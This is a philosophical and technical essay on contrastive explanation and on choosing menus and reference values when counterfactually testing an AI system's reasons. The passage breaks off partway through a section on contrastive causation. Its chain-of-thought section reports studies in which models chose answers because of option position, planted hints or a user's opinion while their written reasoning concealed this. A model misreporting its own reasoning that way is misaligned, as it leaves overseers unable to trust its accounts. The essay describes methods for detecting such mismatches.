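# Contrastive explanation and the choice of alternatives in testing an AI system's reasons

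## What it means to ask for a system's reason

A contrastive explanation says why one thing happened rather than another. In the usual example, someone asked the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he is supposed to have replied, "because that's where the money is". His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other places. Besch and Gerstenberg point out in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (2026), a study of how people interpret such questions, that the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone.

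In the question "why P rather than Q?", philosophers call P, the thing that happened, the fact and Q, the alternative that did not happen, the foil. Sutton and his questioner agreed on the fact but had different foils in mind. The contrast class is the set of alternatives against which someone wants the fact explained. Sutton's contained other places to steal from, such as shops and private houses, while the questioner's contained other ways to live. Speakers seldom state the foil, so listeners have to infer it from context.

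Whether Sutton's reply is a joke or a plain answer depends on the foil. *I rob banks because that's where the money is* (O'Toole, 2013) traced the remark to a magazine article of January 1951 and then to an interview of March 1952. In the interview, Sutton said he had stolen jewels from rich New York women, but they became hard to sell, so he went back to banks because that was where the money was. The reply is a good answer to why he robbed banks rather than stole jewels. *We specialized on banks because that's where the money is* (O'Toole, 2024) reported that another robber, Paul Perritt, had told a Detroit newspaper much the same thing in 1923. Perritt's verb "specialized" shows that he was contrasting banks with other targets. In a 1976 memoir, Sutton denied having said the line and explained that he enjoyed robbing banks, which does answer the original question.

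### Justifying, motivating and explanatory reasons

The word "reason" can mean three things. Suppose a firm asks an AI assistant to recommend a parts supplier, and it recommends a company called Alder. A justifying reason, which philosophers also call a normative reason, counts in favour of the recommendation, such as the fact that Alder charges less than its rivals. A motivating reason is a consideration that guided the assistant, whether or not it was a good one. Perhaps the assistant's instructions told it to favour suppliers that pay its operator a commission. An explanatory reason is anything that explains the recommendation, including facts that neither favour Alder nor guided the assistant as considerations. Perhaps Alder came first in the list, and the assistant tends to pick whatever comes first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes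 the three by the question each answers. One fact can answer all three questions, since a low price can favour Alder, guide the assistant and explain its recommendation.

An agent can also recognise a reason without acting on it. In the encyclopedia's example, a person vacuums the house early in the morning. She will have no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She may take both facts to be reasons and act on only one of them. Similarly, when an assistant lists Alder's price and delivery times in support of a recommendation, the list doesn't show whether it based the recommendation on both or on just one of them.

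People act "in the light of" considerations, but whether an AI system does depends on whether it has a mind, or something close enough to one. Here, a system's "reason" means a consideration on which its choice depended, which leaves that question open. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) observes that when people explain behaviour, they describe a causal chain and also attribute an intention to it, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". They do this with software too. If a translation system always gives "doctor" a masculine form, users may say it believes that all doctors are men, although the system has no explicit set of beliefs. Calling a consideration the system's reason, in the sense used here, makes the causal claim without settling whether there was an intention.

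### Why people test instead of asking

A tester can ask the assistant why it chose Alder, but its answer may not match what caused the choice. The same is true of a chain of thought, the series of intermediate steps that many language models write out before they answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this mismatch. In one experiment, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a multiple-choice prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose whatever was in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning argued for the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the position. In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues planted an explicit answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 usually adopted it but acknowledged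 doing so only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. Newer models have since replaced these two, which were released in early 2025, and Barez and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate the problem. They still regard any notable degree of mismatch as dangerous.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes another case, in which a model answered "no" to a moral question when the prompt included the user's opinion and "yes" when it did not, yet its reasoning never mentioned the opinion. After training aimed at this fault, the model reasoned towards "yes", stated that it was deferring to the user, and answered "no". So a model's account can improve, but finding that the first account was incomplete required asking again without the opinion.

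Giving the transcript to a more capable model does not solve the problem either. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus transcripts of other models' verdicts on questions where the user had stated an opinion, and asked why the models had reached them. Opus cited the user's opinion every time. This was right for the 150 cases per model in which removing the opinion changed the verdict, and wrong for the 150 in which it did not.

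### The counterfactual test

A counterfactual test replaces the question "why did you choose that?" with an experiment. In its basic form it has four steps:

1. Put the question to the system and record its choice.
2. Alter one consideration, such as a price or an instruction.
3. Hold the rest of the prompt fixed.
4. Ask again and compare the two choices.

If the assistant stops choosing Alder when Alder's price goes up, the tester concludes that the price affected the choice. The operative consideration is the one a test identifies in this way. If the assistant still chooses Alder, the tester resets the price and changes something else.

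A system can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers usually repeat each step many times. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to a prompt, edited the prompt, sampled again and compared how often a behaviour occurred. One of their prompts asked a model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and explained in its chain of thought that the show had been a big hit. The show was first in the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses. The show was as famous as before, so fame cannot explain the drop.

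Holding the rest fixed is difficult. Moving the first show to the end of the list, for example, also moved every other show up one place. Karvonen and colleagues screened out edits that changed several variables at once. They also screened out unstable behaviours, such as a story whose heroine changed from Sarah to Anna after trivial rewording. When almost any edit would have some effect on a behaviour, a particular edit can appear to matter.

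A test can also check a model's own account directly. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes building a prompt that changes the factors the chain of thought named as decisive, then checking whether the behaviour changes as the account implies. If the assistant gives Alder's price as its reason and still recommends Alder after a steep increase, the account is wrong or at least incomplete.

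Karvonen and colleagues tested whether looking inside a model helps predict its behaviour. They gave an AI predictor each of three tools that interpret the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. The predictor had to forecast whether a given edit would change a behaviour. None of the tools made it more accurate than it was with the transcript alone. The researchers excluded tools that intervene on the model, since those come close to running the experiment itself.

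### Logits and probabilities

A little of how language models work is necessary to read the results of these tests. A prompt goes in, and the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the probability of output i is

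p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(n))],

where z(i) is the logit of output i and n is the number of possible outputs. The system then picks an output at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The difference between two logits is the log-odds of one output against the other. Suppose the assistant must name one supplier. Alder has a logit of 2, Birch has a logit of 1, and every other output has a negligible probability. The log-odds of Alder against Birch are 1, so the odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the assistant answers "Alder" about 73% of the time.

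Suppose an edit to the prompt reduces the log-odds from 1 to 0.2, so the probability of "Alder" falls to 55%. Whether a tester detects the change depends on what they measure. A tester who looks only at the more likely answer sees no change, because Alder is still ahead. One who reads the logits sees that Alder's advantage has fallen by four fifths. One who draws 30 answers before the edit and 30 after it should expect about 22 for Alder, then 16 or 17, a gap that chance alone can produce.

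Many systems divide the logits by a number called the temperature before they apply softmax and draw an output. A temperature below 1 makes the leading output more likely. Besch and Gerstenberg restricted the models in their study to one-token answers and drew 50 per question at a temperature of 0.7. At that temperature, log-odds of 1 give Alder a probability of 81%, compared with 73% at a temperature of 1.

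Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, avoid sampling noise by keeping one response fixed and measuring how a change to the prompt alters the probabilities the model assigns to the next token. This helps most when the answer is long. If the model writes a chain of thought first, the logits for its final answer depend on the reasoning it wrote in that sample, and a change to the prompt can affect the answer both directly and through that reasoning.

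### Alternatives on two sides

In following the four steps, the tester makes two decisions that are easy to overlook. The tester chooses which other options to include in the menu, the set of options offered to the system, and what to replace the consideration under test with, which is called its reference value.

The reason a test attributes to an AI assistant can depend on which alternatives the assistant was offered. Suppose the assistant chooses a company called Alder. Birch delivers just as quickly but charges more, while Cedar charges the same as Alder but takes a week longer. If Birch is the only alternative, raising Alder's price removes the one difference between them, and the assistant may well switch. If Cedar is the only alternative, Alder still delivers faster after the same increase, and the assistant may well stay with it. A tester would conclude that price was the reason for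 the choice in the first case but not in the second. The philosopher Peter Lipton's difference condition, which requires an explanation of "why this rather than that?" to cite a difference between the two, rests on a similar observation. How much the result changes in a given case can be calculated from the logits.

The reference value matters just as much. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misread a function called randomNum, whose two parameters were named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". Given 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 or made an equivalent error in 26 of 30 responses. With the parameters renamed "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 responses. With "range" and "offset" it made the error about 20% of the time,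 and with "upper" and "lower" about 57%.

How clearly the names caused the error depends on which names they are compared with. Compared with "a" and "b", they plainly did. Compared with "upper" and "lower", it is much less clear, since the error rate falls by only about 30 percentage points. The researchers counted a claimed effect as true if the rate moved by at least 50 points and as false if it moved by at most 15, so this comparison alone would have produced no verdict. All these renamings lowered the error rate, so in this case the choice of reference names affected the size of the effect but not its direction.

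Besch and Gerstenberg give explanations the general form "E happened rather than E′ because of C rather than C′." In a counterfactual test, the tester sets E′, the alternative to the choice, by choosing the menu, and C′, the alternative to the consideration, by choosing the reference value. The thesis to examine is that the test's verdict depends on both. If that is right, "the price moved the assistant's choice" is incomplete until the tester adds which other supplier was on offer and what other price the test used.

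## Explanations that answer "why this rather than that?"

A plain "why?" often has several good, compatible answers, and philosophers took up contrast partly to explain how this is possible. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, traces the topic to a 1972 paper by Fred Dretske on contrastive statements, in which stressing a word signals a contrast. Moving the stress can change what counts as an explanation. David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), asks why he *flew* on his last trip to Brisbane, and answers that he had too little time to go by train. His reasons for wanting to be in Brisbane do not answer that question, because he would have had them however he travelled. A separate literature on stress in causal statements grew out of a 1977 paper by Dretske, and Hitchcock, in *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims*, remarks that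 the two literatures have had little contact.

### Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made contrast part of a general theory of explanation. In *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, a chapter of his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*, he starts with the question of why Adam ate the apple. With the stress on "apple", the question may be why he ate that rather than some other fruit in the garden. With the stress on "ate", it may be why he ate the apple rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" explains the eating but not the choice of fruit. Van Fraassen credits the point to unpublished 1974 work by Bengt Hansson.

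Alan Garfinkel made the same case in a 1981 book with the story of Willie Sutton, in which a priest asks the question. Garfinkel also called a foil a "limited negation". There are countless ways of not robbing banks, and a foil picks out one or a few of them.

Van Fraassen identifies a why-question with three things taken together:

- the topic P, which is the fact that the asker wants explained;
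- the contrast class X, a set of alternatives in which van Fraassen includes P itself;
- the relevance relation R, which settles what kind of thing can count as a reason.

R can vary while P and X stay the same. A father who asks his son why the porch light is on usually wants to hear that the family is expecting company. If they are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit, he wants to hear that the current is reaching the bulb through the switch. In both cases he is asking why the light is on rather than off.

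On this theory, someone who answers "because A" claims that P is true, that every other member of X is false, and that A is true and bears the relation R to P and X. The question therefore has presuppositions. If Smith and Jones both have an illness, it makes no sense to ask why Smith rather than Jones has it, and the right response is to reject the question.

A relevant answer can still be a poor one, so van Fraassen adds that a good answer favours P over the rest of the contrast class. Hansson had proposed that an answer A does this if, given A, P is more probable than the average member of the class. Van Fraassen objects that almost everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers, so by Hansson's standard vitamin C would explain the recovery even if it had no effect. He instead compares the probabilities with and without A. In his example, the class has 1,000 members. Without A, ten of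 them, including P, have a probability of 9.9% each, and the other 990 share the remaining 1%. With A, P has a probability of 9% and each of the other 999 has about 0.09%. A therefore lowers P's probability but makes P far more probable than any alternative.

In this example A has made P slightly less probable, but it has also made P stand out from its nine rivals. P was at first as probable as each of them and is now about 99 times as probable, so its log-odds against each have risen from 0 to about 4.6. A fact's probability and its odds relative to a particular foil can therefore move in opposite directions, and anyone who measures an explanation by its effect on probabilities has to decide which of the two to use. Van Fraassen offers no formula for favouring, and he says he has less confidence in this part of his theory than in the rest.

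He also uses an example from Norwood Russell Hanson, another philosopher of science, about a death on the road. The physician attributes the death to haemorrhage, the barrister to the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder to a faulty brake block and the town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen argues that in a certain sense these do not combine into one complete answer, because one holds fixed what another varies. The planner keeps the faulty brakes fixed and says that the accident need not have happened if the driver could have seen round the corner. The carriage-builder keeps the shrubbery fixed and says that it need not have happened with better brakes.

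### Three accounts tested on the same cases

Van Fraassen's theory leaves open how a foil decides which causes explain and which do not. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, compares three accounts.

Under the exclusion model, which Lipton links to Dennis Temple, we explain why P happened and then note that P ruled out Q. Under Lewis's model, we cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. Under Lipton's own difference model, we cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of the foil, Q. If Smith had syphilis and Jones did not, Smith's syphilis is a cause of what happened to him, and Jones's history has no corresponding event.

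Lipton took the idea from John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a rule for finding causes. Mill compared a case in which an effect occurs with one in which it does not. If the two cases share every possible cause except one, and that one is present only where the effect occurs, it is a cause. Mill's method is used to find the cause of an effect, while a contrastive explanation cites a cause to explain an effect, but both rely on a prior difference between two cases.

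The table applies the three accounts to Lipton's examples. Paresis is a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a minority of them. Monash is the Australian university that invited Lewis to visit in 1979.

| Question | Proposed answer and circumstances | Does it explain? | Exclusion model | Lewis's model | Difference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did Smith rather than Jones get paresis? | Smith had syphilis; Jones did not | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
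| The same | Smith had syphilis; so did Jones | No | No | Yes | No |
| Why did Lewis go to Monash rather than Oxford? | Monash invited him; Oxford did not | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same | Monash invited him; so did Oxford | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Why did Johnson rather than Christie win the race? | They raced at high altitude, which suits only Johnson | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Why did Johnson rather than Williams win? | They raced at high altitude, which suits both | No | Yes | No | No |
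| Why was there a famine in India rather than in Egypt? | India had no food reserves; nor did Egypt | No | No | Yes | No |

The exclusion model gives no explanation for paresis or famine, because Smith's illness did not protect Jones and a famine in India does not prevent one in Egypt. That result is correct where both men had syphilis, but only because the model gives the same result whatever Jones's history. In the race, the model accepts an explanation it should reject. Only one runner could win, so whatever explains Johnson's victory rules out every other runner's. The model therefore counts altitude as explaining why Johnson beat Williams, even though Williams likes altitude just as much.

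As Gijsbers describes it, Temple's own view is that "P rather than Q" means "P and not Q", and that we explain it by explaining each half separately. This version handles the case of Smith and Jones, because it gives each man his own explanation.

Lewis's model handles the case of Johnson and Williams better than the exclusion model does. If Williams had won, altitude would have been a cause of his winning, so it cannot explain why Johnson won instead. Lewis makes the same point about his own travels. He likes places with good friends, good philosophy, cool weather, nice scenery and plenty of trains, and this was part of why he went to Melbourne, where Monash is. It would also have been part of why he went to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington if he had gone to one of them, so it does not explain why he chose Melbourne over them.

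Lewis's condition fails because it applies only to one particular cause. Smith's syphilis could never have given Jones paresis, so it meets the condition even if Jones had syphilis too. The invitation from Monash could not have been a cause of Lewis's going to Oxford, so it counts as explaining why he went to Monash instead, even if Oxford sent an identical letter. Broadening the condition, so that no cause of the same kind would have produced Q, excludes too much, as Lipton shows. Suppose that Lewis only goes where he is invited and that only Monash invited him. The invitation then explains why he went there rather than to Oxford. But if he had gone to Oxford, an invitation would have been among the causes, so the broader condition rules this explanation out.

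The difference model gets all of these right because it depends on what actually happened to the foil. The explanation turns on whether Oxford sent an invitation, not on what an invitation would have done. For the same reason, Johnson's steroids explain why he beat a runner who took none, but not why he beat one who also took them.

The altitude example is harder for the difference model than Lipton's discussion suggests. He uses it to show the strength of Lewis's model, but tests his own with the steroids example. Christie ran at the same altitude as Johnson, so if the difference model is taken literally, the corresponding event is present in Christie's case and altitude cannot explain why Johnson won rather than Christie. The two runners differ in how well they cope with thin air. A defender of the model can cite that difference instead, but must then say whether Johnson's aptitude is a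 cause of his victory in the same sense as the steroids. The same difficulty arises whenever two options share a consideration that favours one of them more strongly.

### What Lipton leaves open

Lipton lists several questions that a fuller account would have to answer, and some of them are directly relevant to experiments.

One problem is how to classify a cause. Suppose Smith and Jones both had syphilis and only Jones received treatment. They differ if the cause is described as "untreated syphilis" but not if it is described as "syphilis". The model has no rule for which descriptions are allowed.

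A related question is what makes an event "corresponding". Cambridge did not invite Lewis to visit, but that does not help explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. The relevant absence is that of an invitation from Oxford. People usually see at once which absence matters, but Lipton admits he has no principled rule for picking it out. He also asks whether the event's absence is enough, or whether the event must also be one that would have been a cause of the foil if the foil had occurred.

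Some contrasts involve only one actual case. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, even though there was no second thermometer whose mercury fell. A field explains why a particle swerved rather than going straight, and the foil is the path the particle would have taken without the field. Lipton's test is easy to apply only when the fact and the foil belong to two actual cases.

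Real cases also seldom involve only one difference. If Alder is both cheaper and faster than Birch, either difference could explain a recommendation of Alder, and the difference model does not determine whether to cite one or both. If Alder is cheaper but slower, the model identifies price as a difference that favoured Alder but does not measure how much of that advantage the slower delivery cancelled.

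Lipton addresses the cases without a second instance by suggesting that a foil like Jones usually stands in for something nobody can observe. People who ask why Smith rather than Jones got paresis typically want to know what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed healthy. They can't examine a healthy Smith, so they look at Jones. Mill's method involves the same compromise. The ideal experiment would compare an instance with itself, but the experimenter settles for a near copy.

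To answer the question about Smith, we have to imagine a different outcome and work back to what would have been different beforehand, and such questions are vague. If Johnson had lost, many earlier things might have been different, in him or in the other runners. A specific foil reduces the vagueness by narrowing the outcome, from "Johnson lost" to "Johnson lost to Christie". It also holds part of the past fixed. Suppose drought struck India in a year when the government had stored no grain. If we ask why there was a famine that year rather than in other years, when reserves were just as low, we hold the lack of reserves fixed and the answer is the drought. If we ask why there was a famine in India rather than in other countries with a drought, we hold the drought fixed and the answer is the lack of reserves. A peasant and an official of the World Health Organization might give these two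 answers respectively, and both would be right. The foil also holds fixed similarities the asker doesn't know about, because the explanation leaves out everything the two cases have in common.

Lewis distrusted questions about how the past would have differed if the present had been different. On his usual reading, the past would have been the same, and a small violation of the actual laws of nature would have produced the different present. Lipton replies that Lewis's own model depends on changes in the past. To say that his liking for friends would have been a cause of his going to Oxford, Lewis has to imagine the letters, bookings and conversations that would have led him there.

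An experiment on an AI system has an advantage over Mill's because the tester can give the same system the same prompt with one thing changed, whereas nobody can rerun Smith's life without the syphilis. The experiment also runs forwards, from a changed consideration to the choice that follows, which avoids the vagueness of backward questions. But it answers a narrower question. If the assistant recommends Birch after Alder's price goes up, the tester has found one change that would have produced Birch, though other changes might have done so too.

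Lipton argues that a contrastive explanation can be more useful in practice than a complete account of causes. Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, long the standard theory of explanation, treats an explanation as a valid argument from laws and particular facts to the event being explained. Suppose a car is belching black smoke and its owner receives a full argument of this kind. Many of the facts in it are also needed for the engine to run at all, so removing one might just stop the car. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is more likely to help the owner find what to repair.

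### Compatible and incompatible contrasts

The fact and the foil need not exclude each other, though "rather than" suggests that they do. In the thermometer example they exclude each other, since mercury cannot rise and fall at once, but in the Smith and Jones example both could be true. Lipton calls contrasts like that of Smith and Jones compatible, and his case against the other two models relies heavily on them.

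In his thesis *Explanation and determination*, Gijsbers (2011) argues that "Smith rather than Jones" is a different kind of contrast, which combines two questions: why Smith got paresis rather than not getting it, and why Jones did not get it rather than getting it. Each question has its own contrast class, with incompatible members. He calls the pair a contrast of parallels, which requires that the contrast classes have the same form, the actual outcomes differ, and the same generalisation explains both. For Smith and Jones, we apply "people with untreated syphilis, and no others, get paresis" once to each man. Gijsbers sets aside the fact that many people with untreated syphilis never get it. To answer "why did Jones rather than Smith win first prize in the essay competition?", we apply "whoever writes the best essay wins" only once, and it settles the matter for both writers.

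Gijsbers and Lipton also disagree about what ordinary contrastive questions presuppose. If someone asks why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, and Adam had planned to eat both, Gijsbers thinks a good answer must begin by correcting the question. Lipton thinks a person who asks why Jane rather than Frank won the Philosophy Prize will not withdraw the question after learning that the committee sometimes awards two prizes. The questioner may believe that the outcomes exclude each other without the question presupposing it.

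The disagreement has limited consequences for the three models. If Gijsbers is right, paresis and famine are the wrong cases for testing an account of "P rather than Q", but the incompatible cases are still enough to show the faults in the exclusion model and in Lewis's. Lewis could not go to Monash and Oxford at the same time, and only one runner could win the race. Lipton's view that Jones is a stand-in for a healthy Smith is also close to Gijsbers's, since both think the underlying contrast is an incompatible one about Smith himself.

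The distinction matters for interpreting tests. "Why did the assistant recommend Alder rather than Birch for this order?" has one contrast class, because the assistant could name only one supplier. "Why did it recommend Alder for this order and Birch for that one?" is a contrast of parallels. Any difference between the two orders could answer the second question, whereas an answer to the first has to favour Alder over Birch.

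### Does every explanation have a foil?

Contrastivists hold that every explanation explains why a fact holds rather than some foil, even if nobody states the foil. Non-contrastivists hold that contrastive explanations reduce to explanations of single facts.

The main argument for contrastivism is that plain why-questions are ambiguous, as the examples of Adam's apple and Sutton's banks show. Khalifa, who calls himself a "card-carrying" contrastivist, adds the question of why Jane did well in chemistry. The explanation of why she did well rather than John is very different from the explanation of why she did well in chemistry rather than in biology. Khalifa cites many writers who have found the idea useful in their work, including van Fraassen, Lipton, Lewis, Garfinkel, Hitchcock and Eric Barnes, but not all of them accept the general claim. Lewis treats plain why-questions as a legitimate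 separate kind. Gijsbers counts Hitchcock as an opponent, reports that Lipton was agnostic, and says that Barnes claimed only that explanations without an apparent foil are often contrastive.

Examples cannot prove a claim about all explanations, and Gijsbers notes that a non-contrastivist can accept all of these. Perhaps Sutton did explain why he robbed banks, and the priest wanted to know more. Or perhaps a full answer to "why did you rob banks?" combines the answers to all its contrastive versions, and Sutton gave only part of it.

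Non-contrastivists have proposed several ways to do without foils. John Carroll and Temple split "P rather than Q" into "P" and "not Q". David-Hillel Ruben required an explanation of P together with the fact that P's happening prevented Q. Michael Strevens required a causal explanation of P and a model of the most likely way for Q to have happened, chosen so that the actual events that contradict the model are causes of P. All these accounts include an explanation of P in the explanation of "P rather than Q". The debate has stalled here because a contrastivist who doubts that anyone can explain P by itself has no reason to accept any of them.

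Lipton gives the example of going to see *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. If he is right, a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact alone, and explaining the contrast need not include explaining the fact.

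Carroll replied that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds this hard to believe, because a preference only ranks options. Someone can prefer contemporary plays to older ones and hate both. Gijsbers imagines a man who keeps stabbing his own hand with a knife and, when asked why, says that putting it in a fire would hurt more. His answer may explain why he is using a knife rather than a fire, but it hardly explains why he is stabbing himself.

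Hitchcock's version of non-contrastivism can account for the case. In his analysis, to explain why P rather than Q is to explain P while taking for granted that either P or Q happened. Suppose a theatregoer has a 10% chance of seeing *Jumpers* tonight, a 10% chance of seeing *Candide* and an 80% chance of staying at home. We then learn that she dislikes older plays. The chance of *Candide* falls to 1% and the chance of staying at home rises to 89%, but the chance of *Jumpers* remains 10%. If we take for granted that she saw one of the two plays, however, learning of her dislike raises the probability that it was *Jumpers* from 50% to about 91%.

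If we assume that either P or Q occurs, only the odds of P against Q matter, because every other outcome is ruled out. When P and Q are possible next tokens from a language model, those odds depend only on the difference between their logits.

In the earlier thesis, Gijsbers drew a contrastivist conclusion from the same case. Someone answering a contrastive question may take "P or Q" for granted, and a theory of isolated facts does not supply that permission. He proposed reading a plain "why P?" as "why P rather than not P?", which allows only the trivial assumption that P either happened or did not. This gives the rule that a contrastive question gets no harder to answer if its fact becomes less specific or its foil more specific. So explaining why the assistant chose Alder rather than Birch is never harder than explaining why it chose Alder rather than anything else, since choosing Birch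 is one way of not choosing Alder.

Lipton thought that a contrastive question can also be harder to answer than a plain one. He said that to explain why Kate rather than Frank won a prize, one has to show that her essay was better than his, not just that it was good. If her good essay were enough to explain why she won, this would be such a case, and Gijsbers's rule would be false. Gijsbers answers that it isn't enough, because if Frank wrote a good essay too, or might have, Kate's good essay leaves open why she won. He thinks that Lipton mistook a relevant fact for an explanation.

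The strongest examples of explanation without a foil involve chance. Half of any collection of radon-222 atoms decays within 3.825 days, and which atoms do so is, as far as physicists know, a matter of chance. Lewis holds that we can explain why a particular atom decayed by describing the causal history that gave it that chance. He thinks we cannot explain why it decayed rather than not, however lopsided the probabilities, because the same history would have preceded the other outcome. Van Fraassen's notion of favouring is more permissive, since an answer that raises the odds of P against its rivals favours P even if the outcome still depended partly on chance. The two views give different verdicts on a language model that draws its answers at random. If the odds of "Alder" over "Birch" are 2.7 to 1 and the model answers "Alder", Lewis would say that nothing explains why this draw produced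 Alder rather than Birch. There is still an explanation of why the odds were 2.7 to 1 rather than even, and repeated sampling can measure those odds.

Paul Humphreys and Paul Markwick argued that people sometimes ask for an explanation with no foil in mind. Gijsbers agrees, but thinks such a question can be read as contrastive unless the asker wants to know everything that made a difference to the fact. On his view, a complete, non-contrastive explanation of a fact would answer every contrastive question about it, and each contrastive explanation is a fragment of that whole. This idea of a complete explanation comes from Peter Railton's "ideal explanatory text", an account of an event that leaves nothing out. Nobody can write one, so every actual explanation covers a limited set of contrasts. Gijsbers concludes that no substantial issue remains between contrastivists and their opponents.

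One of van Fraassen's arguments counts against this settlement. He rejects the claim, sometimes made, that an omniscient being would have the complete explanation of an event and that contrasts merely reflect human limitations. A being with no particular interests, he replies, would have no why-questions, and so no explanations in our sense. A being with interests would ask context-dependent questions, as we do, and its only advantage would be always having the information to answer them. He denies that this information is itself an explanation, because it explains something only in relation to a question, just as a person is a neighbour only in relation to someone else.

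## Causes that are relative to an alternative

Explanations often cite causes, so if explanations depend on foils, causation may too. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argued in "Contrastive Causation" (2005) that causation relates four things, whereas the usual view is that it relates two events, a cause and an effect. In his view, the full form of a causal claim is "C rather than C* causes E rather than E*", where C and E happened and C* and E* are alternatives that did not. His "Causal Contextualism" (2013) gives a rough test for such a claim, which is whether E* would have happened if C* had happened.

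The corresponding test for the two-place claim "C causes E" is that without C, E would not have happened. The test doesn't specify what would have happened instead of C. Schaffer shows why this matters with the example of a railway switch with three settings. "Local" sends a train slowly to the station, "express" sends it there fast, and "broken" derails it. Someone sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive slowly. Whether the setting caused them to arrive seems to depend on which other setting we compare it with.

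| Cause and its alternative | Effect and its alternative | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Local rather than broken | Slow arrival rather than derailment | Yes |
| Local rather than express | Slow arrival rather than fast arrival | Yes |
| Local rather than broken | Slow arrival rather than fast arrival | No, because the broken setting would have derailed the train |
| Local rather than express | Slow arrival rather than derailment | No, because the express setting would also have been safe |

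All four claims are about the same setting and the same arrival. Only the alternatives differ.

### Why the cause needs an alternative too

Some philosophers add a foil only for the effect, as in "C causes E rather than E*", but the cause needs a foil too. Suppose, for illustration, that a certain lung disease develops in 1% of people who never smoke, 10% of moderate smokers and 25% of heavy smokers. Moderate smoking makes the disease ten times as likely as not smoking does, and less than half as likely as heavy smoking does. The effect in both comparisons is getting the disease rather than staying healthy, so whether moderate smoking promotes the disease or protects against it depends on what it replaces.

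Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, analyses a drug trial from Paul Humphreys that has the same structure. Ten patients receive a placebo, ten a moderate dose and ten a strong dose, and their chances of recovery are 20%, 40% and 90%. On a standard probabilistic theory, C causes E if E is more probable with C than without it. Patients who did not get the moderate dose have an average chance of recovery of 55%, so the theory implies that the moderate dose prevents recovery. If the trial had more than five placebo patients for every two on the strong dose, that average would fall below 40%, and the moderate dose would count as a cause of recovery. But whether a dose works should depend on the drug and the patient's body, not on how many other people received a placebo.

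Humphreys's solution was to compare each cause with a neutral state, which in this trial is the placebo. Hitchcock objects that some causes have no suitable neutral state. Suppose we want to know how a blood pressure of 180/120 affects someone's chance of surviving the year. If the neutral state is a pressure of zero, this dangerously high pressure counts as helping people survive. If it is the healthiest pressure, say 120/80, then a pressure of 120/80 counts as having no effect on survival. If it is the average for the group, the answer depends on how healthy everybody else is.

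The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin instead make the alternative part of the causal claim. A moderate dose promotes recovery relative to a placebo and hinders it relative to a strong dose, and both are objective facts. Hitchcock accepts this for most causal claims but thinks the underlying fact is a curve that gives the probability of the effect at every value of the cause. A contrastive claim compares two points on that curve. This also explains why some causal questions have no good answer. In a variant of the trial, the chance of surviving without complications is 20% on the placebo, 30% on a moderate dose and 10% on a strong one. We can't say whether "taking the drug" helps without specifying the dose.

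A causal claim can also have several alternatives to the cause and several to the effect. Northcott (2008), in *Causation and contrast classes*, replaces C* and E* with sets of alternatives and concludes that causation is well defined only in "uniform" cases, in which either all or none of the alternatives to the cause are related in the right way to the alternatives to the effect. "Moderate smoking rather than some other amount" is not uniform. A test that tries both a higher and a lower price and reports the average result might not be uniform either, because the average depends on how often the tester used each price.

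### What the alternatives are meant to solve

The four-place form is meant to solve several old puzzles, including one about how we describe events. Suppose that the tennis player John McEnroe is tense and serves awkwardly. His tension caused him to serve awkwardly, but it did not cause him to serve, because he was going to serve anyway. But there was only one serve, so if causation relates two events regardless of how we describe them, the tension either caused that serve or did not.

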